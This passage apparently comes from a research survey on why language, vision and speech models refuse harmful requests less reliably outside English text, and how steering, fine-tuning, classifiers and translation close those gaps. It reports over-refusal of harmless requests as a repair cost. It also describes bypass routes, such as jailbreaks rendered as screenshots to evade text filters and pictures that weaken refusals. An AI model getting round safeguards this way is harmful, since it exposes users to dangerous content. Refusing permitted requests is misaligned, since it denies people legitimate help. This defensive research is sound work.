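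These results do not directly contradict the high AUCs. A silhouette score compares whole vectors, so differences unrelated to harm can lower it, while the AUC measures separation along a single direction. Harm could therefore be readable along that direction in Bashkir even though the clusters are poor. Ivanova also counted every answer that was not a refusal as compliance, so some of the Bashkir and Tajik answers counted this way may have been as useless as the Somali ones that Dahir found in small models. The machine translations may also have introduced errors, since Ivanova checked them using knowledge of related languages instead of native fluency.

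### From detection to refusal in Sarvam-30B

Sarvam-30B is an open-weight model for English and the major Indian languages that reasons in writing before it answers. It is a mixture-of-experts model in which most layers contain 128 small networks, called experts, and send each token through only six. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) traced how the model refuses in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. They paired each of 100 harmful requests with a closely matched harmless one to limit how much the probe could rely on topic.

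They first estimated a harm direction for each language and compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. At layer 11, in the middle of the network, the English direction and the Indian-language directions had an average cosine of 0.90. A probe at that layer identified the language of the text 40% of the time, down from 99.6% near the input. The model therefore represented harm there in a form that depended little on language.

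As in the three smaller models, the signal was weaker outside English. Before scaling, the English direction was 37.4 long and those for the other languages were 22 to 25, so harmful and harmless requests were further apart in English.

To study refusal separately, Kompella and Mahajan compared the model's internal state when it refused with its state when it complied. The resulting refusal direction was almost at right angles to the harm direction in every layer, with a cosine of 0.10 or less. Its length was 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, the last layer. Detecting harm and producing a refusal therefore seem to be separate steps in this model, and it can detect harm without refusing.

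When the researchers added the harm direction once, at layer 10, it made refusal words more likely for about two layers but did not change the output. When they added it again for every new token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made the model refuse about 13% of the harmful requests.

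The boost was the same for harmful and harmless requests, so its different effects on them must come from the model's own state. This supports the weak-signal explanation more strongly than the classifier-guided test by Aziz and colleagues, in which the classifier chose which requests to boost.

The experts offer a possible account of where the signal gets lost. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in a layer whose use was most closely related to harm. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of shared experts divided by the number of different experts on the two lists combined. Two lists of ten that share six experts contain 14 different ones:

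6 ÷ (10 + 10 − 6) = 0.43

That was the average overlap between English and the Indian languages at layer 11. At layer 18 it was 0.03, no more than chance. The model may detect harm in the same way in English and Hindi, for example, but then use different experts to act on it. Refusal training in English would then strengthen only the experts used for English.

This remains a hypothesis. If harm had little influence on which experts were chosen in the last layer, both lists would be mostly noise, and that alone would reduce the overlap. The overlap fell in the same way in a second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which answered 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. That model did not reason before answering, so testing it could not establish whether refusal also builds up over many tokens in other reasoning models.

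### Text directions and pictures

Vision-language models usually inherit their refusals from a text model, so a refusal direction estimated from text might also work when the harm is in a picture. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) tested this by asking five models to caption harmful and harmless pictures. They estimated each direction from typed requests alone and strengthened it at one layer, but only when the model's internal state already leaned towards refusal.

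| Pictures refused | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 43.3% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 68.1% | 0.1% | 7.3% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% | 70.4% | 0.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% | 78.5% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

After the boost, all five models refused many more harmful pictures than harmless ones, so they had already detected some of the harm without refusing. But some of the captions they gave before the boost may have been legitimate.

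The best layer for the boost varied by model. In early tests, boosting produced the most refusals of harmful pictures at layer 31 in Gemma 3, layer 16 in Qwen3-VL and layer 19 in InternVL3.5. The same kind of boost at layer 10 in Gemma 3 made the model refuse 96.4% of harmless pictures.

The method also needed a correction, because in Gemma 3 the internal states for harmless pictures aligned with the refusal direction about as strongly as those for harmful ones. D'Incà and colleagues subtracted the average internal state for plain images in random colours, which removed most of the effect of having a picture in the input. Without this step, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of harmless pictures.

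*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) describes an opposite effect, in which a picture shifts the model's internal state so that the model treats an unsafe request as safe. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in LLaVA-1.5 7B in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*. Of 63 requests that the model refused as text, it refused 15.9% with a picture attached. Subtracting the average shift that a harmless picture causes at layer 16 raised this to 61.9%, while a random change of the same size made no difference.

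Both effects can be real, because models react differently to a picture. Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that a blank image made some models stricter and others looser. Yin and colleagues compared the picture shifts in LLaVA-1.5 13B and Pixtral 12B and found that they were almost at right angles and that neither worked in the other model.

The size of the recovery is uncertain. Yin and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases at the start of each answer. By that count, subtracting the shift raised refusals by an average of 41 points across five models. When another language model classified the answers, many more counted as refusals before the subtraction, and the average gain was only 8 points.

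### Hazards that the model sees but misses

When a request is harmful only in combination with a picture, refusal seems to fail at an earlier step. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) made 60 pairs of pictures that differ only in one small region, such as a traffic light that changes colour. They showed three models each picture with a question such as "Can I cross now?" and asked whether the combination was safe.

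The models judged an unsafe picture safe in 78 cases. In 61 of these, they still answered correctly when the researchers asked directly about the changed detail, such as whether the light was red. In 54 of the 78, they were right about both pictures in the pair, which is harder to do by luck than answering a single yes-or-no question correctly. Most of the failures therefore happened after the model had seen the hazard.

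The team then copied parts of the internal state from the safe version into the unsafe one, layer by layer, to see which parts changed the verdict. The verdict depended on the changed region of the picture in early layers, the words after the picture in middle layers, and the final token in later layers. When a model identified a hazard but not its significance, the information had not passed from the picture to the words. Making those words draw more on the relevant parts of the picture corrected 32 of 59 such cases.

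This fits the second explanation best. The model detects the red light but does not connect it with the plan to cross, so it recognizes little harm. However, the experiment asked for an explicit safety verdict, and a model that gives the right verdict might still answer the question in an ordinary conversation.

### Where spoken requests trigger refusal

In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee looked for the part of a speech language model that its refusals depend on. They used 588 harmful requests read by a synthetic voice, each paired with a harmless request on the same subject. They measured how strongly the model leaned towards refusal from the first token of its answer:

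refusal margin = ln(probability of a refusal opening ÷ probability of a compliant opening)

In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the harmful-versus-harmless direction at layer 16 of 28 lowered the average margin by 7.10, from 6.85 to −0.25, which divides the ratio by e^7.10, or about 1,200. Removing the corresponding direction where the audio enters the language model lowered the margin by only 0.013. The largest effects in the other four models were also in the language model rather than at the audio connection.

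A direction estimated from typed requests worked almost as well on speech, with 99% of the effect at layer 16. Speech seems to trigger much the same refusal mechanism that the model learned from text. This would help explain why strong models refuse plainly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. The experiment is less informative about why refusals fail, because Qwen2.5-Omni refused all the harmful spoken requests in its baseline test.

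At layer 8, a probe could separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.997, but removing the direction there lowered the margin by only 0.10. High probe accuracy can therefore be a misleading guide to how much a direction affects refusal. The harmless requests also followed fixed templates. When Foo and Lee re-estimated the direction with naturally worded ones, its effect at layer 16 fell from 7.10 to 1.79, so much of the original direction may reflect phrasing.

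A large change in the margin did not always change the answer:

| Effect of removing the direction | Layer | Fall in refusal margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 16 | 7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral Mini | 18 | 5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 20 | 7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 20 | 6.03 | 0% |

Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with higher margins, so their margins may have had to fall further before the models complied. A model can also give a safe answer after a first token that leans towards compliance.

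### How far these results reach

Even if adding a signal restores refusal, that does not prove the model failed because it lacked that signal. In Qwen2.5-Omni, adding the layer 16 direction to harmless requests raised their refusal margin by 7.24. A strong enough boost may therefore produce a refusal in Amharic whether or not the model had detected any harm. The evidence for the weak-signal explanation is strongest in Sarvam-30B, where a uniform boost mainly affected harmful requests. The explanation is much less certain for Qwen in Amharic, where many boosted requests still got no refusal.

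The choice of models also limits these findings. Nearly all have between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and the three that Aziz and colleagues tested date from 2024. The strongest commercial models show much smaller gaps on plain requests, and outside researchers cannot read their internal states. Their remaining failures could have a different cause.

Most of this work also examines finished models, so it cannot show whether adding a language or input type weakened refusals that had worked before. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) found in *Tongue-Tied* that teaching a model a new language can weaken its refusals even when all the training data are harmless.

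## Repair experiments: what closes a gap and what it costs

Many models seem to detect harmful requests in a new language or input type but don't refuse them, so a repair may not have to teach them again what is harmful. Researchers have tried repairs at four points between the request and the answer.

| Where the repair acts | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Developers train the model on refusals in the new language or input type, mixed with ordinary answers | Kinds of harm and forms of answer that the new examples leave out |
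| Internal activations | Developers push the model's internal state towards refusal, either while it runs or through extra training | Harm that the model never learned to refuse in text |
| Safeguard classifier | A separate model reads the new language or input type and blocks harmful requests or answers | Languages that the classifier reads poorly |
| Conversion to English text | Translation, transcription or captioning turns the input into text that existing filters can screen | Whatever the conversion loses or gets wrong |

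Refusal training and extra training on activations change the model itself, while classifiers and conversion protect only the product around it.

### Finding and closing a gap: points and boxes

Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, found a gap, tried a simple repair that failed, and then closed most of the gap with training. Many vision-language models can answer a question by marking a point or drawing a box on a picture, which is called visual grounding. A robot may then move to the marked object, or a software agent may click on it, before anyone checks the answer. The request is still a picture and text, but the answer takes a new form.

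The team built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. Both requests in a pair had the same picture and question, but one asked for an answer in words and the other for a point or box. Of these pairs, 659 concerned direct harm, 14,578 invited a stereotype (such as by asking which people in a street scene use drugs), and 164 concerned robots that could hurt people or damage things. The five models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three open-weight models.

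| Average refusal rate | Answer in words | Point or box | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 62.9% | 19.4% | 43.5 |
| Stereotypes | 75.9% | 16.7% | 59.2 |
| Robot safety | 43.8% | 12.7% | 31.1 |

The grader counted an empty answer or a box around something plainly irrelevant as a refusal. Some of these may have been failures to find the object, so the true gap could be wider.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, refusing 74.1% of the direct-harm requests for a point or box. VisionReasoner-7B refused 86.1% of the stereotype requests when answering in words, but only 0.6% when asked to mark someone. It writes out its reasoning before answering, and that reasoning favoured refusal for 64.5% of the stereotype requests, yet the model marked someone in more than 99% of its answers.

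The simple repair was a system prompt, an instruction that a developer gives the model before any request. One version told the models to refuse dangerous or unethical requests, and another also said they could refuse by giving dummy coordinates. With the second version, Claude's refusals on robot safety rose from 39.6% to 73.2%. VisionReasoner's refusal rate stayed below 5% throughout. Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals rose from 9.7% to 39.5% on direct harm but fell from 15.0% to 11.8% on stereotypes. The same prompt also made it refuse 43.7% of harmless requests in one test, up from none. With either prompt, all four models tested still refused less often when they had to mark the picture.

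Shayegani and colleagues then fine-tuned (trained further) Qwen3-VL-8B and VisionReasoner-7B. Each training set had 120 to 300 refusals, 1,400 to 2,200 answers to harmless requests, and 1,548 ordinary object-locating tasks. They made two versions of each model, one that declines in plain words and one that declines by returning dummy coordinates, so that software expecting coordinates keeps working. The table shows the plain-words versions.

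| Point-or-box requests refused | Qwen3-VL, before | Qwen3-VL, after | VisionReasoner, before | VisionReasoner, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 9.7% | 96.5% | 3.9% | 97.4% |
| Stereotypes | 15.0% | 92.8% | 0.6% | 95.8% |
| Robot safety (not in training) | 4.9% | 68.9% | 3.0% | 85.4% |

Across all four versions, refusals rose by 77 to 95 points on direct harm and stereotypes, and by 64 to 85 points on robot safety. The models' ability to locate objects hardly changed.

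The robot result matters most because users will send kinds of harmful requests that no developer thought to include in training. A model can do well on familiar kinds by learning their typical wording or the look of their pictures. The robot requests came from a different source and involved a different kind of harm, so the gain on them is better evidence that the models learned to refuse harmful requests for points and boxes in general.

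It is also the least certain result. With only 164 requests, the margin of error on Qwen3-VL's 68.9% is about 7 points. That model refused 97.2% of requests that endangered a person, but 59.0% of those that endangered the robot and 64.0% of those that endangered property. The team had no matching set of harmless robot requests, so part of the gain could come from the model refusing more robot requests in general, including harmless ones.

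### Refusal training in ten African languages

For training, Azime and colleagues set aside about 960 AFRIGUARD requests in each of the ten languages, roughly half of them harmful. They prepared a refusal or a helpful reply to each, using the same process as for the requests. They also generated a larger set covering 40 countries, without human checks.

The team fine-tuned two small models, Tiny Aya Earth and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 already adapted to African languages, then tested how well they sorted requests into safe and unsafe. It measured this with an F1 score, which falls with both missed harm and false alarms and is 100 when there are neither. Tiny Aya Earth's score rose from 75.5 to 86.8 in the African languages. The adapted Qwen improved mainly in English, from 41.8 to 82.0, and got worse at naming the type of harm.

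These F1 scores measure how well the models recognize harm, not whether they refuse. In the models' answers, Azime and colleagues found fewer useless replies and more that clearly refused or redirected the user to safe help. That is an improvement in languages where many harmful requests had failed only because the model wrote poorly. But the F1 scores do not show how many harmless requests the retrained models refuse.

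Azime and colleagues also tried teaching the models to state a safety label and category before answering. This improved Tiny Aya Earth's answers but made the adapted Qwen's worse, even in English.

### Moving picture requests across the refusal boundary

*MMALIGNER* uses the finding that a refusal direction learned from text still works when a picture is present. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured how far they had to push a harmless request along that direction before the model refused it, and took the median distance for 20 requests as the refusal boundary. They did this separately for text and pictures. In Qwen2.5-VL, 91.6% of harmful typed requests lay beyond the boundary, compared with 42.6% of the versions with pictures.

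The repair retrains the model so that harmful requests with pictures end up just past the boundary. Let δ be a request's distance past it, negative if the request falls short. Training then reduces this penalty:

penalty = 0.5 × ln(1 + e^(−δ)) + 0.05 × max(0, δ)²

A request that falls short of the boundary by 2 has a penalty of 0.5 × 2.13 = 1.06. At 1 past the boundary, the penalty is 0.16 + 0.05 = 0.21, but at 5 past it rises to about 1.25. The second term keeps training from pushing requests so far that the model's writing suffers. A further penalty keeps the internal states for harmless requests close to where they were.

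Training used 200 pairs of requests from MM-SafetyBench and took about six minutes of GPU time. The team tested the models on the remaining MM-SafetyBench requests and on two other collections, VLGuard and SaLAD. SaLAD covers risks in daily life.

| Harmful requests refused, before → after | MM-SafetyBench | VLGuard | SaLAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 25.4% → 100% | 8.4% → 100% | 10% → 65% |
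| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 29.2% → 99.2% | 21.2% → 99.8% | 20% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 36.5% → 100% | 47.5% → 100% | 30% → 80% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 61.3% → 100% | 67.9% → 100% | 35% → 85% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 200 requests reached only 67% on MM-SafetyBench, averaged over the four models. *MMALIGNER* lowered scores on two general tests of image understanding by an average of 1.1% and 1.6%.

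The near-perfect figures may overstate how often the repaired models refused, because the grader was told to count a mere description of the picture as a refusal. In two printed examples, the repaired LLaVA-NeXT described the picture instead of declining. SaLAD is a harder test of how far the repair extends, but all its percentages are multiples of five, so the sample may have been as small as 20.

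Later training can also weaken the repair. After the team fine-tuned the repaired models on 1,000 ordinary requests, the models' average refusal rate on MM-SafetyBench dropped to 83%, while the rate for models repaired with ordinary fine-tuning dropped to 44%. The method depends on refusals that the model already learned from text, so Zhang, Li and colleagues exclude harm that exists only in the image, such as sexual pictures.

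### Steering speech models while they run

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, adjust a speech model's activations without retraining it. They took 100 harmful requests in synthetic speech, ran each one with and without a typed refusal sentence added, and averaged the internal states:

direction = average with the refusal sentence − average without it

To protect harmless requests, they removed any part of this direction that lay along the ten main directions in which harmless spoken requests vary. They then added a tenth of what remained to the model's internal state for each token of the answer.

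They measured the result on 250 other harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one in similar words. The balanced refusal rate combines the share of harmful requests refused (H) and the share of harmless ones refused (F):

balanced refusal rate = [H + (1 − F)] / 2

| | Harmful answers, before | Harmful answers, after | Balanced refusal, before | Balanced refusal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
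| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6% | 10.8% | 70.2% | 80.0% |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6% | 10.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 42.0% | 31.2% | 71.8% | 80.2% |
| Voxtral Mini 3B | 34.0% | 30.0% | 71.4% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 7.2% | 5.2% | 95.3% | 94.0% |
| MiDashengLM | 12.8% | 0.0% | 57.2% | 53.2% |

Qwen2-Audio, the oldest of these models, improved most. Voxtral barely changed, and Qwen3-Omni had little left to repair. MiDashengLM stopped giving harmful answers, but its balanced rate of 53.2% means it refused harmful requests only about 6 percentage points more often than harmless ones. It may have been refusing nearly everything. General ability, which the team tested in Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio, changed by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

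Lin and colleagues used a typed sentence because directions estimated from speech had weakened refusals. In one test, they added a direction running from harmful to harmless speech, and Qwen2-Audio's harmful answers rose to 84.0%. They concluded that speech activations are unsuitable for steering. But a refusal direction runs the opposite way, so the one they added could be expected to weaken refusals in text too. A direction from answered to refused spoken requests also failed in both main models, which is better evidence for their conclusion. However, Foo and Lee changed refusals in Qwen2.5-Omni with a direction estimated from speech.

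### Safeguard classifiers for many languages

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for 17 languages on 1.91 million examples. About 1.47 million of these were machine translations of WildGuardMix, and the rest came from real conversations with chatbots. The table compares the F1 scores of their 7-billion-parameter version with those of DuoGuard, an earlier and much smaller multilingual classifier.

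| F1 score | PolyGuard, English | PolyGuard, other languages | DuoGuard, English | DuoGuard, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 93.9 | 86.4 | 89.2 | 41.8 |
| RTP-LX | 91.3 | 83.2 | 91.8 | 50.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 74.4 | 69.5 | 70.9 | 49.4 |
| XSafety | 72.1 | 35.3 | 61.2 | 26.0 |

PolyGuard narrowed the language gap on the first three tests but not on XSafety. None of the 11 classifiers tested scored above 45 on the non-English part of XSafety, so the test itself may partly explain this. Size explains some of PolyGuard's lead, but its smallest version, which is about as large as DuoGuard, still scored 73.6 on the non-English part of MultiJail.

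Translation mostly preserved the harm in the training examples. When people judged a sample, their majority verdicts on the English and translated versions nearly always matched. But translated English data cannot cover dangers specific to another country. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that newer classifiers are reported to support more languages, up to 119 for Qwen3Guard, but still rely heavily on machine-translated English examples.

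Local data can help close the gap. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a small classifier for Singapore that handles English, Chinese, Malay and some Tamil. The Singapore government already uses it. Azime and colleagues trained a classifier with 270 million parameters for African languages that was competitive with models up to 30 times its size, though it still performed better in English.

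Another approach is to train on a few languages and rely on transfer to the rest. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) sorted 100 languages into eight groups by how similarly an existing multilingual model represents them, and trained a classifier on one or two languages from each group, 13 in all. They report that it outperformed other classifiers of its size. Their tests outside English used machine translations, which may be easier to classify than text people actually write. *MrGuard* (2025) presents a classifier that reasons before deciding, and it also outperformed the classifiers it was compared with in languages it wasn't trained on.

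Training on translated examples can make a classifier flag harmless text in other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that a classifier trained only in English missed many translated harmful requests. Translating only the harmful training examples then taught the classifier to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it confidently flagged a Chinese sentence about nice weather. The final version balances harmful and harmless examples in each language.

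### Converting the input to English text

Translating every request into English would let developers keep their English filters. In the tests by Azime and colleagues, most classifiers did better on English versions of the African-language requests, DeepSeek V4 Flash by about 15 points. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the English versions were the originals. A working filter would have to translate from Hausa or Wolof and would inherit any mistakes in the translation.

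Words inside a picture are easy to convert to text, and OpenAI already screened text extracted from images when it launched GPT-4V. A scene without words needs a caption, which can omit the dangerous detail. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested ECSO, which replaces the picture with a caption when the model's first answer looks harmful. It added almost seven seconds per request. On MM-SafetyBench, it also lowered the share of harmless answers in three of four models, including a drop from 86.0% to 53.6% in Qwen2.5-VL. This is strange because ECSO intervenes only after an answer that looks harmful, so the team's implementation may be at fault.

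For speech, conversion means transcription, which removes the child's voice or slurred speech that may be the only sign of risk.

### Does a repair help where nobody trained it?

Repairs often help with new kinds of harm, as with the robot requests and SaLAD. They also often help in languages not used in the training. English-only training by Krasnodębska and colleagues, for example, restored most refusals in 11 other languages. Repairs transfer less reliably from one form of answer to another.

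Shayegani and colleagues changed the safety examples in Qwen3-VL's training mix. When the only refusals in training were replies to requests for an answer in words, the model's refusals of those requests on direct harm rose from 78.0% to 86.5%, but its refusals of requests for a point or box fell from 9.7% to 1.8%. When all the safety examples asked for a point or box, refusals rose to 94.2% for points and boxes and 95.6% for words.

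The comparison is uneven because the words-only mix had 20 refusals and the other had 100. Shayegani and colleagues reply that 20 were enough to improve refusals in words. The words-only mix also kept the 1,548 ordinary tasks of locating objects. The model always gave coordinates in these tasks, which may have strengthened its tendency to comply. A developer who adds refusals in one form and ordinary tasks in another could therefore make the model less safe in the second form.

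*MMALIGNER*'s training on pictures only slightly changed how often the models refused typed requests. On one test of harmful text, refusals rose by 2 to 7 points across the four models. On another, LLaVA-1.5's refusals fell by 3 points, while the other models' refusals stayed the same or rose slightly.

### The cost in harmless requests

In tests, the repairs made models refuse anywhere from almost none to more than half of harmless requests, depending on the repair and on how closely those requests resembled harmful ones.

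| Repair | Harmless requests tested | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-and-box training, Qwen3-VL | Counterparts of the direct-harm requests | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| Point-and-box training, Qwen3-VL | MOSSBench, a separate over-refusal test | 15.3% | 24.7% |
| Point-and-box training, VisionReasoner | MOSSBench | 2.3% | 13.0% |
| *MMALIGNER*, average of four models | Ordinary requests with pictures | 0.4% | 1.3% |
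| *SARSteer*, Qwen2.5-Omni | Spoken requests worded like harmful ones | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Safety prompt, Qwen2.5-Omni | The same spoken requests | 0.0% | 54.4% |

Point-and-box training increased refusals of harmless requests by about 10 points on MOSSBench, which was not part of the training data, but by less than 3 on requests like those in training. A developer who checks only familiar harmless requests will therefore underestimate the increase. *MMALIGNER* reports a low figure for such refusals, but it comes from easy requests. The printed examples concern economic growth and vaccines, so they show little about how the repaired models treat harmless requests that sound risky.

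*SARSteer* used a stricter test. In Qwen2.5-Omni, its method had only small side effects, but it also reduced harmful answers less, from 42.0% to 31.2%. The safety prompt reduced them further, to 25.2%, but made the model refuse more than half of the harmless requests.

Harmless training examples limit over-refusal if they take the same form as users' requests. When Shayegani and colleagues removed the harmless examples asking for an answer in words, along with the matching refusals, over-refusal on MOSSBench reached 55.0%. When they removed all the examples meant to prevent over-refusal, Qwen3-VL refused at least 99.8% of harmful requests for a point or box, but also every harmless request in the stereotype test.

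## How quickly developers closed the gaps: release documents and repeated tests

A fix that works in an experiment protects users only once a developer ships it. Two kinds of records help establish when that happened. Developers publish a system card with most major models, describing the safety tests they ran before release, and outside researchers sometimes repeat old tests on newer models.

These records suggest that developers often fixed the failures they had looked for before launch. The gap between languages, which outsiders made public in 2023, had nearly disappeared on one standard test in most large models by 2026. Several other failures have no known repair date.

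### Pictures: GPT-4V in 2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures, in 2022. It gave the first outside users access in March 2023 and released the model widely that September. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes what OpenAI tested and changed before the wide release.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-4V still refused harmful requests typed as text and found that it did so as well as the underlying language model. Adding image input had apparently not weakened the existing refusals.

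OpenAI then looked for ways around those refusals. It turned a large collection of known text jailbreaks into screenshots, because a filter that searches typed text for suspicious wording cannot read words inside a picture. The card shows how an early model and the launch model answered one example. Overall, OpenAI reports "significant progress in refusing disallowed prompts".

Some of that progress came from further training. OpenAI replaced some of the words in existing harmful text requests with pictures, so that neither the remaining text nor the pictures were necessarily harmful alone. People removed the poor examples, and the model learned to refuse the rest. Afterwards it refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in internal tests. OpenAI had also built test requests by replacing words with pictures, and if the 97.2% comes from those, it is weak evidence of how the model handled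 harm in other forms.

The other repair, outside the model, used software to extract any text from an uploaded picture and a moderation classifier to score it. With both repairs in place, OpenAI met its internal target of refusing 100% of one set of screenshots, which contained requests from an existing text refusal test, not the collection of jailbreaks. The 100% measures the model and the classifier together, so it does not show how often the model would have refused without the classifier.

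Extracting text from an image works only if the harmful content is legible writing. Three years later, requests with pictures could still get past refusals in some OpenAI models, such as GPT-5.4-mini in the *MMALIGNER* comparison.

OpenAI also launched GPT-4V with known failures. The model usually refused to write about a well-known hate group if the user named it, but it did not always refuse when the name or symbol was obscure. It sometimes wrote songs or poems praising hateful figures or groups when the user supplied a picture of them without naming them. OpenAI added refusals for some of the obvious cases and acknowledged that others remained. In 2026, the ten open-weight models tested on VISAFE-EVAL still had the most difficulty with harm that appears only in the scene.

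OpenAI chose broad refusals for pictures of people. GPT-4V declined more than 98% of requests to identify someone and most questions about traits such as age or race. This was a drawback for users of Be My Eyes, an app that describes photographs to blind people, because many of them wanted to know what they, their friends or their relatives looked like. OpenAI called its approach conservative and said it was designing a way for the app to describe faces without naming anyone.

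The card has a little evidence about ordinary use. OpenAI sampled requests that alpha testers made in July and August 2023, and 20% asked for a general explanation or description of a picture. OpenAI used the sample to look for risky requests, including medical questions and attempts to identify people. But a system card comes out at launch, so it cannot show how often people misuse a new input type afterwards.

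### Speech: GPT-4o in 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o in stages, first with only text output and later with voice. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, dated August 8, 2024, describes a limited alpha of the voice mode. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had tried successive versions of the model from early March to late June. Ten people tested the earliest version, and 65 tested the final candidates in the phone app.

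To compare text with speech, OpenAI converted its existing text safety tests to audio with a speech synthesiser. It then graded transcripts of the spoken answers by the same rules as written answers.

| GPT-4o at launch | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were not unsafe | 95% | 93% |
| Harmless requests not refused | 81% | 82% |

The unsafe rate was 5% in text and 7% in speech. Over-refusal was almost the same in both, at 19% and 18%, so the model had not become generally more or less willing to refuse in speech. OpenAI concluded that refusals trained for text had carried over to audio.

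A difference of 2 points might also be due to chance, depending on the size of the test. The margin of error would be almost 5 points either way with 200 separate requests in each channel, and about 1.5 points with 2,000.

OpenAI added a classifier here too. It transcribed what the user and the model said, ran its existing text moderation on the transcripts, and blocked the answer in certain high-severity categories. This could stop a harmful answer that the main model had failed to refuse, as long as the harm was evident from the words.

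OpenAI noted that the synthetic recordings used in the tests may not represent users' intonation, background noise or people talking over one another. It had seen anecdotal signs that poor sound quality, noise, echoes and interruptions made the model less safe, and the card lists this problem among those whose fixes were at an early stage or still in development. A separate test with three of OpenAI's own voices and 27 recorded samples found no difference in safety across voices, but all 27 samples were in English.

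Testers got GPT-4o to repeat false information and invent conspiracy theories aloud, as earlier GPT models had done in text. They worried that a voice, especially an emotional one, would make such material more persuasive. But when OpenAI measured persuasion, it rated the voice mode as low risk and text as slightly above the threshold for medium risk. Of its four categories of severe risk, OpenAI tested only persuasion in audio as well as text.

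OpenAI set a stricter standard for erotic and violent material in speech than in text, because hearing it may affect people more than reading it. A model that behaved identically in both could therefore fall short of OpenAI's standard for speech, even though a comparison with text would show no transfer gap.

### Failures that speech made possible

GPT-4o could also fail in ways that are impossible in a typed conversation. For example, someone might play a recording and ask who is speaking. OpenAI wanted the model to refuse if it could identify the speaker only by voice, but to answer if the words were enough, as with a famous quotation.

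| Correct responses | Early GPT-4o | Released GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Should refuse to identify the speaker | 83% | 98% |
| Should identify the speaker | 70% | 83% |
| Questions about a speaker's traits | 60% | 84% |

Both kinds of identification request improved, which a simple increase in refusals could not achieve. The two measures from signal detection theory show how much of the change was better judgment. Suppose that every failure to identify a permitted speaker was a refusal. The early model then refused 83% of the requests it should have refused and 30% of those it should have answered:

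sensitivity: d' = z(0.83) − z(0.30) = 0.954 − (−0.524) = 1.48

threshold: c = −[0.954 + (−0.524)] / 2 = −0.22

For the released model, the shares were 98% and 17%:

sensitivity: d' = z(0.98) − z(0.17) = 2.054 − (−0.954) = 3.01

threshold: c = −[2.054 + (−0.954)] / 2 = −0.55

The model became stricter, but its ability to tell the two kinds of request apart also doubled. This repair is better than most that researchers have tested on open-weight models, although it covers one narrow kind of request.

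In rare cases GPT-4o also began to imitate the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI trained it to use only approved voices and added a classifier that ends the conversation if the voice changes. In internal tests the classifier caught every meaningful change. About 4% of its alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false. OpenAI expected it to cut off some harmless non-English conversations.

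The model should refuse some questions about traits, such as how intelligent a speaker is, and answer others cautiously, such as what accent a speaker has. With 84% accuracy at launch, it handled about one in six of these questions wrongly. In later tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o-Audio's refusals of such questions still varied widely by subject.

### Release documents in late 2026

Developers now replace their models every few months, and refusals can weaken between versions even if the models accept no new kinds of input. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, describes the model's safety results as broadly comparable to those of the previous version, Opus 5. But Opus 5.5 was slightly less likely to give harmless answers to single harmful requests, mainly when they concerned illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better on biological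 weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic had earlier found Opus 5 comparable to the version before it, Opus 4.8.

Small changes like these can distort measurements of a transfer gap. If a developer tests Bengali on one version and English on the next, the difference may come from the update rather than the language, so the developer has to test both on the same version.

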